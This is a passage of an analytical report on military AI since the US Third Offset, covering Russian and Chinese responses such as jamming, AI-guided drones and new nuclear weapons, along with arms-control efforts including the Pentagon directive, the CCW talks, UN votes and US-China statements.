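
### Whether software is easier to copy than a stealth fighter

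In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli dispute the assumption of many American officials that China could copy new weapons quickly through trade, espionage and commercial technology. They argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation is harder than it was a century ago. Each added component can interfere with others in ways that designers discover only by building and testing. The solutions depend on experience that engineers and companies accumulate over years and never fully write down, so stolen blueprints do not contain everything needed to build the weapon.

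"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares Germany's imitation of British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Germany succeeded fairly quickly because its civilian industry already had most of the necessary skills. China had much more difficulty, especially with jet engines, despite extensive espionage and access to foreign technology.

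Software seems at first to be an exception, because a stolen program runs exactly as the original does. AI researchers often don't even need to steal, since leading companies have published many of their methods and tools. A Chinese contractor can adapt a capable model such as DeepSeek's for the PLA in a few months.

Gilli and Gilli's argument also assumes that the follower lacks experience, which is only partly true of China. Chinese companies have trained their own large models and dominate the market for small drones. In these fields China resembles Germany before 1914 because its civilian industry already has many of the skills a military rival needs.

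Besides a model, a battle network needs sensors, secure radio links, accurate records of targets and staff who recognise when the software is wrong, and all of these have to work together under attack. The United States found this difficult with Replicator, even though it had plenty of drones to choose from and a strong software industry. Chinese authors describe problems that Gilli and Gilli would expect, such as poor data, unreliable networks and inadequate testing. China also cannot buy some of what it lacks. For example, no company sells the recordings of American submarines that a model needs to identify them.

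Advanced chips fit the argument even better than stealth aircraft do. Making them requires specialised machines and manufacturing experience that China has spent years trying to acquire. China could therefore catch up in software that recognises tanks well before it can make enough of the best chips or operate a reliable network across the western Pacific. Combat experience is equally hard to copy. American staff have used Maven against thousands of targets in Iran and changed it after a disastrous mistake, whereas the PLA has had to learn mainly from exercises and other countries' wars.

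## Russia's response

Russia faced the Third Offset with a much smaller economy than China's and conventional forces weaker than NATO's. Vasily Kashin, a researcher in Moscow, and Michael Raska of the Rajaratnam School in Singapore described a two-part response in *Countering the U.S. Third Offset Strategy* (January 2017). Russia was developing many of the same technologies as the United States, but on a smaller scale. It was also "countering the Third Offset Strategy with the First Offset Strategy", by which they meant giving priority to nuclear weapons.

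In a separate paper that month, *Russian Perspectives on the Third Offset Strategy*, Kashin (2017) wrote that Russia had so far done nothing primarily in response to the Third Offset. The two statements are compatible because the Pentagon had been working on robots, hypersonic weapons and missile defence for years before Chuck Hagel announced a third offset, and Russia had been responding to that work all along.

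Kashin found that Russian researchers saw China as the main target of the Third Offset, with Russia and Iran as secondary ones. They worried most about the nuclear balance, because American advances in cyber warfare and hypersonic missiles might one day weaken the nuclear forces Russia relied on. They also expected the United States to restrict exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. A Russian journal article, *The U.S. Quest for New Technological Foundations of Military Superiority*, attributed the Third Offset partly to tight American budgets and suggested that its content might change once budget limits eased.

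### Robots that mostly failed to arrive

Russia's clearest act of emulation was the Advanced Research Foundation, which it set up in October 2012, two years before Hagel's speech, to pay for long-term military research. President Dmitry Medvedev had proposed it in 2010, and early official statements suggested it would be modelled on DARPA. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin argued in July 2012 that after 20 years of stagnation Russia would struggle to catch up with Western weapons "the ordinary way". Kashin thought that in practice the foundation worked more like Soviet defence research than like DARPA. It began with medicine and biotechnology but was soon funding robots, hypersonic vehicles and underwater craft.

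In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that autonomous systems could fundamentally change how the military operates, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military*. The paper links Russia's growing interest in them to its experience in Syria from 2015. The Jamestown Foundation's *Is Russia on the Doorstep of the Seventh Military Revolution?* quotes Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu's prediction that industry could "very soon" mass-produce military robots. One official target was for robots to make up 30 percent of Russia's military equipment by 2025.

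Ground robots never came close to that share. Russia tested the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, in Syria, and in 2018 Russian military researchers reported that its operators had repeatedly lost radio contact with it and that it had trouble firing on the move. A handful of prototypes of Marker, the Advanced Research Foundation's combat robot, reached Ukraine in early 2023. Rogozin had said they would hunt Western tanks, but there is no public evidence that they ever fought one. The National Interest's *Russia's Master Plan to Crush the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy* quotes an earlier warning from Kashin and Raska that Russia's mainstream media preferred high-profile, mostly unrealistic weapons and that professional journals were a better guide.

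The Russian military also wanted a faster battle network. In March 2018 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, described an "automated reconnaissance and strike system". He wanted it to double the accuracy of strikes and to cut the time between finding a target and hitting it by a factor of 2.5. Defense One (2018) compared the system to Project Maven, then about a year old. But Soviet theorists had proposed a very similar "reconnaissance-strike complex" by the early 1980s, so the idea did not have to come from the United States.

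### Jamming the network

Electronic warfare is a cheap way to disrupt expensive weapons. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint at ground level that a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. A missile that loses the signal has to rely on less accurate instruments, and a drone that loses its radio link may crash. In the 2000s General Alexander Burutin, one of Putin's military advisers, had already called for an "asymmetric response" to other countries' costly new systems.

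Russia began developing its jammers before the Third Offset. They were already bringing down Ukrainian drones when Robert Work described them in December 2015, a year after Hagel's speech, and no army can design, build and field such equipment in a year. The jammers threatened the satellite navigation and radio links of the Second Offset. Here the influence ran mainly from Russia to the United States, because Russian jamming was one reason Work wanted weapons that could find their targets without GPS. In 2017, Kashin and Raska still listed a new generation of electronic warfare systems among Russia's long-term priorities.

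Jamming has worked much better for Russia than ground robots have. By 2024 it had made some American satellite-guided shells and rockets in Ukraine far less accurate. But Ukraine also jams satellite signals. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone can now navigate by stored pictures of the terrain instead of satellite signals.

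Russia has also prepared to attack satellites. It has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five divisions of mobile nuclear missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, think the laser may be intended partly to blind spy satellites.

A more drastic project would use a nuclear weapon in orbit. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing one and that it would endanger satellites. Stationing it in space would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and detonating it could damage Russia's own satellites. In April 2025 a Russian satellite that may have belonged to the project appeared to be spinning out of control. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) cites German intelligence reports from November 2026 that Russia could deploy a nuclear weapon in space within two months, which the Kremlin denies.

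### Cheap drones with foreign computers

Russian military AI has made its clearest progress in small drones. On 6 July 2026 Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. The Russian news site Meduza (2026) summarised a *New York Times* investigation into how the drone probably worked:

1. Before launch, an operator programs it to fly to a place such as a petrol station and loads images of the terrain.
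2. The drone uses its camera and the stored images to stay on course. It has no antenna for contact with an operator, so there is no radio link to jam.
3. Near its destination, the software looks for the kinds of object it has learned to recognise.
4. It picks one, probably a propane tank in this case, and flies into it.

That probably makes the Molniya an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, although a person had already chosen the petrol station. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a stake in the story, and the *New York Times* report did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. But its reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack.

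Each computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. According to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), Ukrainian specialists have also found it in a Shahed variant from June 2025 and in the V2U drone, where it is part of a Chinese mini-computer. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian intelligence counted 93 foreign electronic components in another Russian drone.

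The war explains these drones better than the Third Offset does. Ukraine was not responding to an American strategy, yet it has been testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, because it faces the same jamming. The timing also fits the war, since Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia began only in May 2026, more than 11 years after Hagel's speech. If Russia had mainly been carrying out its plans from the 2010s, the ground robots should have done better.

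Imports made the drones possible despite Russia's weakness in AI. In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) argues that Putin's foreign policy then undermined Russia's ambition to lead. The seizure of Crimea in 2014 had already isolated Russian academics, and the full-scale invasion of 2022 drove many technology workers abroad. Russia still lags in the most advanced models but has invested in narrow military uses that need only a cheap foreign computer.

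Kashin described an earlier stage of this dependence, when Russia responded to the Western sanctions of 2014 by replacing German engines in some of its naval vessels with Chinese ones and negotiating for Chinese satellite electronics. He expected the Third Offset to bring Russia and China closer together in military technology, but the sanctions were already doing so. *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a RAND study by Marcinek and Han, recommends enforcing export controls to slow Russia's work on robots. Such controls will be difficult to enforce on a small computer that civilian customers buy all over the world.

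### Nuclear weapons that avoid missile defences

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented a set of new strategic weapons to the Russian parliament. According to RFE/RL's annotated transcript, *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, he explained them as a response to the United States leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002 and building missile defences, which he said would eventually be able to intercept all of Russia's missiles. He did not present them as an answer to American AI or robots.

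An ordinary ballistic warhead coasts along a predictable arc once its rocket burns out, so defenders can use radar to calculate where an interceptor should meet it. Most of the new weapons are meant to prevent this. The Avangard glide vehicle manoeuvres in flight. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, flies low and can take very long detours. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, travels underwater. Sarmat is a more traditional intercontinental missile, but Putin said it could attack over either pole and that its short boost phase made it harder to intercept.

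The table gives an early date for each weapon, which is not necessarily when work on it began.

| Weapon | Early date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | 2004: first test of the system | In service with one regiment, and a second may not be fully ready |
| Sarmat | 2011: development contract | Second successful flight test in May, and apparently entering service by November |
| Poseidon | 2015: design appears on Russian television | Not believed operational in March |
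| Burevestnik | 2016: flight tests under way | Launch site unfinished in March |
| Kinzhal, an air-launched hypersonic missile | 2017: trial service | In regular use against Ukraine |

Avangard and Sarmat predate the Third Offset. Poseidon and Burevestnik probably do too, because a small reactor takes years to develop. In 2004, ten years before Hagel's speech, Putin said Russia aimed to make any missile defence "useless".

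The weapons have had a mixed record. Russia planned to deploy Sarmat in 2018 but did not fly it successfully until April 2022. At least three tests then failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, and an explosion in September 2024 badly damaged the test silo. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* published a June satellite image of crews preparing to load a Sarmat into a silo in Siberia. Burevestnik had only two partial successes in at least 13 tests before October 2025, when it appears to have made its first long flight.

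Kristensen and colleagues expect Russia to deploy up to 46 Sarmat missiles, each with as many as ten warheads. These missiles prolong the first-strike danger that MIRVs created in the 1970s but hardly add to it, since Sarmat replaces an old Soviet missile that carries about the same load.

Russian commanders also hoped hypersonic missiles would make them less dependent on nuclear weapons. In 2018 Gerasimov said that precision weapons, including hypersonic ones, would let Russia shift a fundamental part of strategic deterrence to non-nuclear forces. Russia has since fired two hypersonic missiles, Kinzhal and Zircon, at Ukraine with conventional warheads. In November 2026 it commissioned the first submarine to carry Zircon as standard armament, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Nuclear Submarine Perm, First Standard Carrier of Zircon Missiles* (2026). But Ukraine says it has shot down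 Kinzhals, which Russia had called impossible to intercept.

### When the weaker side relies on nuclear threats

China has the industry to compete with the United States in drones and perhaps in AI, but Russia does not. Russia has relied on its nuclear forces to compensate, as Eisenhower did when the Soviet army was larger than the American one. Kristensen and colleagues list the weakness of Russia's conventional forces among the motives for its nuclear modernisation, along with missile defence, prestige and parity with the United States.

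The comparison with Eisenhower's policy has limits. In 2017 Kashin described Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons as increasingly numerous, but the US government's estimate of those warheads has fallen from 2,000–4,000 about 15 years ago to no more than 2,000 now. US Strategic Command predicted a large increase in 2020, but it has not happened.

Russia has widened the circumstances in which it threatens to use nuclear weapons. Its 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack endangered the state's existence. The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty of Russia or Belarus. It also allows for nuclear use on reliable warning that a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones is crossing Russia's border. A massed launch of conventional drones into Russia could therefore become grounds for a nuclear strike, and the Pentagon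 is now buying such drones in large numbers.

Such threats are hard to make credible, as American officials discovered in the 1950s. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear force, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Russia's threats may have done more to keep NATO troops out of the war, though nobody can prove that they were the reason.

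An American advantage would be most dangerous if it seemed to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Kashin and Raska observed that Moscow takes any such threat very seriously and starts planning countermeasures at once. Better sensors and precision missiles could pose that threat even if the Pentagon bought them for a war with China.

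## Attempts to limit military AI since 2012

In November 2012, two years before Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons. Diplomats began discussing international rules in 2014. Since then, governments have voted on military AI at the United Nations and endorsed voluntary declarations, and the United States and China have reached a few understandings with each other. None of these measures has required any country to give up a weapon.

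### The Pentagon's directive

Carter wanted above all to prevent accidents, which the directive calls "unintended engagements." The definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists covers any use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. Jamming, decoys or an unforeseen battlefield situation could cause one.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. For example, an officer might send a drone to patrol an area for an hour and destroy any air defence radar it finds. If the officer knows the area and has good reason to expect that the drone will attack only enemy radars, that may be enough human judgment, even though nobody approves each attack. The same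 order might not be acceptable near a civilian airport.

Other requirements are more specific. Operators need clear feedback on what the weapon is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. A new autonomous weapon also has to go through a special review:

1. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the plan.
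2. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, and lawyers check that the weapon complies with the law of war.
3. Before troops receive the weapon, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the research chief.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from special review, as well as supervised defences that protect bases and ships from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, is not subject to review because the directive covers only weapons.

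In January 2023, Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help them. Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits, and that advocates and experts thought it would make the process easier to follow. A clearer process could lead to more autonomous weapons, since developers had found the old one unclear.

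Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are, or whether the Pentagon has ever turned down a dangerous proposal. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon repeatedly over several months whether it had approved any autonomous weapon under the revised directive, and officials declined to answer.

The June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered another update also required the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision. The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Congress may also set rules. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved some, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

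### The Geneva talks from 2014 to 2025

International talks have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose protocols each prohibit or restrict one kind of weapon. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their latest protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

CCW members first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, the month Robert Work took office as deputy secretary. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon.

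In 2023 the members asked the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW 2025), without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Much of the argument since then has been about what role people must play in the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. American officials prefer "human judgment", the directive's term, because "control" could mean that an operator has to supervise the weapon after launch. A draft from early 2026 used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, some participants complained that the draft omitted earlier language on making weapons predictable, reliable and traceable.

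### What the three powers want

The United States argues that existing law is adequate and that voluntary rules can help countries apply it. In 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct. In 2023 it joined several allies in proposing draft articles identifying autonomous weapons that the law of war already prohibits, such as weapons that nobody could aim at a specific military target. The articles would have clarified the law without adding to it.

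Russia also says that existing law covers autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a 2024 Russian paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. Russia has been more willing than the United States to use procedural objections to delay the talks.

China's position sounds much more favourable to a ban. In 2016 it suggested a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, and in April 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a position paper that month, China also listed five characteristics that a weapon must have to meet its definition.

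The table applies China's definition to the Russian Molniya drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, assuming the drone worked as Ukrainian officials and experts described.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's 2018 paper | The Molniya drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguably, since nobody could contact it after launch |
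| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes, because it had no antenna |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No, because it looked for particular kinds of object |
| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | No sign of this |

The Molniya would not count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the Chinese definition, even though it chose its own final target. Neither would a swarm that an operator could call back, nor a missile defence system with an off switch. A weapon with all five characteristics would be almost useless to any army, since it would attack that army's own troops as readily as the enemy's and nobody could stop it. Indiscriminate attacks are also already illegal. China could therefore accept a ban on such weapons without cancelling any programme it is likely to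 have.

A more generous interpretation is that China wanted to start with the most extreme weapons because everyone might agree to ban them. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the same five characteristics, and "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control. But most of the weapons that worry other countries would count as acceptable, and China has not said in detail what human control over them would involve.

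### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's Dutch chair told delegates, in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations, that the group had finished its report on 4 September 2026 and adopted it by consensus. On 5 September the Dutch foreign minister announced that the 128 members had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). As recently as March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had noted that international forums used no agreed definition. The agreement was therefore progress, although campaigners thought the United States and Russia had badly weakened the report.

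At their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, the members then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the American and Russian governments preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

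Russia objected to the conference's usual practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak, and the dispute disrupted the opening day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Most members still supported Schialer's proposal early in the week.

The proposal then became weaker with each draft. Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter openly favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026):

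1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, meaning that they had not agreed on them. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the wording of the 2023 mandate.
2. On Friday afternoon the members discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Nobody seemed sure what that meant, because the CCW is already a framework for protocols.
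3. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday they were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the text said "elaborate", and the other phrase was gone.

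Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* report that the talks ended shortly before 5:00. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus, and the members will then decide whether it should be binding.

Delegates heard that the Russian ambassador had no instructions allowing any negotiations. If that is true, no wording would have produced a treaty mandate that week, and the supporters' concessions gained them very little. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but under the consensus rule Russia alone could have blocked a mandate.

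The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, thought more had been achieved. He told AFP that the next two years should help establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would now have to pursue it outside the CCW.

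### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so Russia and the United States cannot block its resolutions. Austria and 42 co-sponsors introduced the first one on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The resolutions are not binding, but they show how each government's position has changed. The October 2026 vote in the table took place in the First Committee, where the Assembly's members discuss disarmament before a final vote.

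| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |
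| October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Russia voted against all six. China abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York. In December 2024 Human Rights Watch blamed a few countries, notably the United States, for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. By October 2026 the text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations".

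The United States more likely stopped voting in favour because its policy changed under President Trump than because the wording became stronger. In 2024, under President Biden, it voted for a resolution on military AI in general, but a year later it voted against a similar one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution asked only for further study and informal meetings.

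Some countries near Russia moved the other way. In 2024, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in a UN vote on autonomous weapons, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. A year later, only Poland among the six abstained and none voted against, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows. Ukraine's shift is notable because the country is developing such weapons.

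The nuclear resolution had the least support. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The American, British and French governments had all said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes do not mean that they want machines to make those decisions. The resolution went well beyond the final decision to cover whole systems of sensors, computers and radio links.

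### Voluntary declarations

In February 2023, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The State Department proposed its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit.

Countries that endorse the declaration agree to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train AI operators, and test systems throughout their working life. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments closely resemble the Pentagon's rules, so the United States had little to change.

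The first version of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The State Department removed that passage before it issued the final text in November 2023. The declaration has no inspections or penalties, and neither China nor Russia was among the 58 states that had endorsed it a year later.

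The REAIM summits began with wider support. They are open to companies and academics as well as governments, and the hosts left Russia out of the first two.

| Summit | Document | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

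China accepted the Call to Action, which was very general and did not directly address autonomous weapons. The Blueprint for Action was more specific and included the passage on human control of nuclear decisions that the State Department had dropped from its own declaration. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, China accepted a similar but narrower principle in a statement with the United States, so the subject of nuclear control was probably not the only obstacle to its endorsement.

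Reuters reported in February 2026 that both the United States and China had declined to sign a document in Spain setting out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their rivals did.

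As with the UN votes, the United States more likely refused because the Trump administration objected to international rules on AI in general than because it objected to these terms. The Pentagon already accepted most of these ideas in its own directive, and the United States had endorsed the more specific Seoul document 17 months earlier.

### American and Chinese understandings

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The two leaders also agreed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly.

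The Lima statement was the first time China had joined the United States in committing to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is only one sentence long, however, and covers only the last step in a longer process. Software could still detect a supposed missile launch, estimate where the missile was heading and recommend a response. The president would still formally make the decision, even with only ten minutes to decide and no independent way to check the warning. The statement includes no way for either country to show that it is complying. It also leaves out conventional weapons, which are the ones most likely to use AI in a war over Taiwan.

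The two governments returned to the subject under President Trump. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such a channel is a confidence-building measure, like the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. American officers could use it, for example, to explain that a software fault had caused a drone to stray towards a Chinese ship. It would help only if the Chinese side answered quickly and believed the explanation. China has sometimes left American military calls unanswered in a crisis, including after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

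Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account of the talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the strongest claim, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement.

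If Bessent is right, the understanding reached in Lima on nuclear weapons now covers all military decisions. But China has not confirmed his version in writing, and a later American or Chinese official could deny that it existed. Even a written version might change little, because being "involved" is a weak requirement. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone would meet it, as would the people who approved the strike on the school in Minab.

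### Whether these efforts changed anything

Supporters can point to ideas that have spread. In 2012 the Pentagon was almost alone in having a public policy on autonomous weapons. By 2024 dozens of states had endorsed a declaration based largely on that policy. China joined the United States in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In Geneva, all the main military powers have now agreed to draft an instrument of some kind. The Swiss foreign ministry said this showed that progress was possible despite geopolitical tensions, according to Ticinonews' *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026).

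Shared standards can matter even if they are not binding. If a government has promised to test its weapons and train its operators, its own lawyers and officers can cite that promise when they object to a careless programme. The agreed definition of an autonomous weapon should also make countries less likely to argue while meaning different things by the term, as China and the United States often did.

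Critics reply that armies have kept buying and using the weapons. Russia attacked with the Molniya drones while its diplomats were arguing in Geneva that existing law was sufficient. The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts as its twelfth combatant command. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the November conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*), but the delegates deleted those words.

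The critics have the better evidence so far. No government has publicly cancelled or delayed a weapon because of any of these measures. The directive is the one most likely to have led to a cancellation or delay, since officials can use it to stop a programme, but the Pentagon keeps the results secret. Maven, the system with the best-documented effect on civilians, falls largely outside the rules on autonomous weapons because people approve its targets.

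The American reversals also suggest that the new norms are weak. Between late 2024 and early 2026, the United States turned against two UN resolutions and a REAIM document similar to ones it had supported, and it seems to have faced no noticeable consequences. A binding treaty would be harder to abandon, but states could still do so. By December 2025, several members of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines reportedly intended to withdraw.

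American forces still keep people in charge of many attacks, as in the Air Force's July 2026 missile test with an uncrewed jet. The directive may be part of the reason, but commanders also fear hitting their own aircraft and do not yet trust the software. Restraint seems most secure with nuclear weapons, but its cause is also hard to identify there. A president or party leader has strong reasons not to let a machine decide whether to use them, so the Lima statement may have recorded a choice both leaders would have made without it.

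## Whether the Third Offset won an advantage and made rivals follow

The United States gained a lead from both Cold War offsets and later lost much of it. It is harder to say whether the Third Offset produced a lead and, if so, when it began.

| | First Offset | Second Offset | Third Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Larger Soviet army in Europe | Larger Warsaw Pact forces, with nuclear threats losing credibility | Chinese and Russian guided weapons and A2/AD |
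| Technology | Nuclear weapons, later MIRVs | Precision weapons, stealth, battle networks | AI, autonomy, human-machine teaming |
| Who owned it | The US government | The Pentagon and its contractors, drawing on commercial electronics | Mostly commercial companies, in China as well as the United States |
| Start of the US lead | 1945 (bomb), 1970 (MIRVs) | 1983 (stealth aircraft in service), 1991 (success in war) | No clear date; Maven in use from December 2017 |
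| Rivals field an answer | 1949 (bomb), 1974 or 1975 (MIRVs) | About 2010 (anti-ship ballistic missile), 2017 (stealth fighter) | By 2015 (Russian jamming), 2025–26 (Russian AI-guided drones) |
| Kind of answer | Emulation | Countermeasures, with some emulation | Emulation and countermeasures, plus nuclear weapons in Russia |
| Limit agreed | 1972: launchers and missile defences, but not warheads | None on guidance; treaties of 1987 and 1990 limited some missiles and heavy weapons | None on weapons; a 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear use |

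Ownership explains part of the difference. In 2017 Elsa Kania wrote in The Strategy Bridge that the American military had held an uncontested advantage in the technologies of the Second Offset, while China was contesting the newer ones. But the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb within four years, even though the American bomb was a closely guarded state secret. The Second Offset's lead lasted longer because a whole battle network is difficult to build. That difficulty also protects the Third Offset's networks, but not its individual drones or object-recognition software.

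### The advantage by 2026

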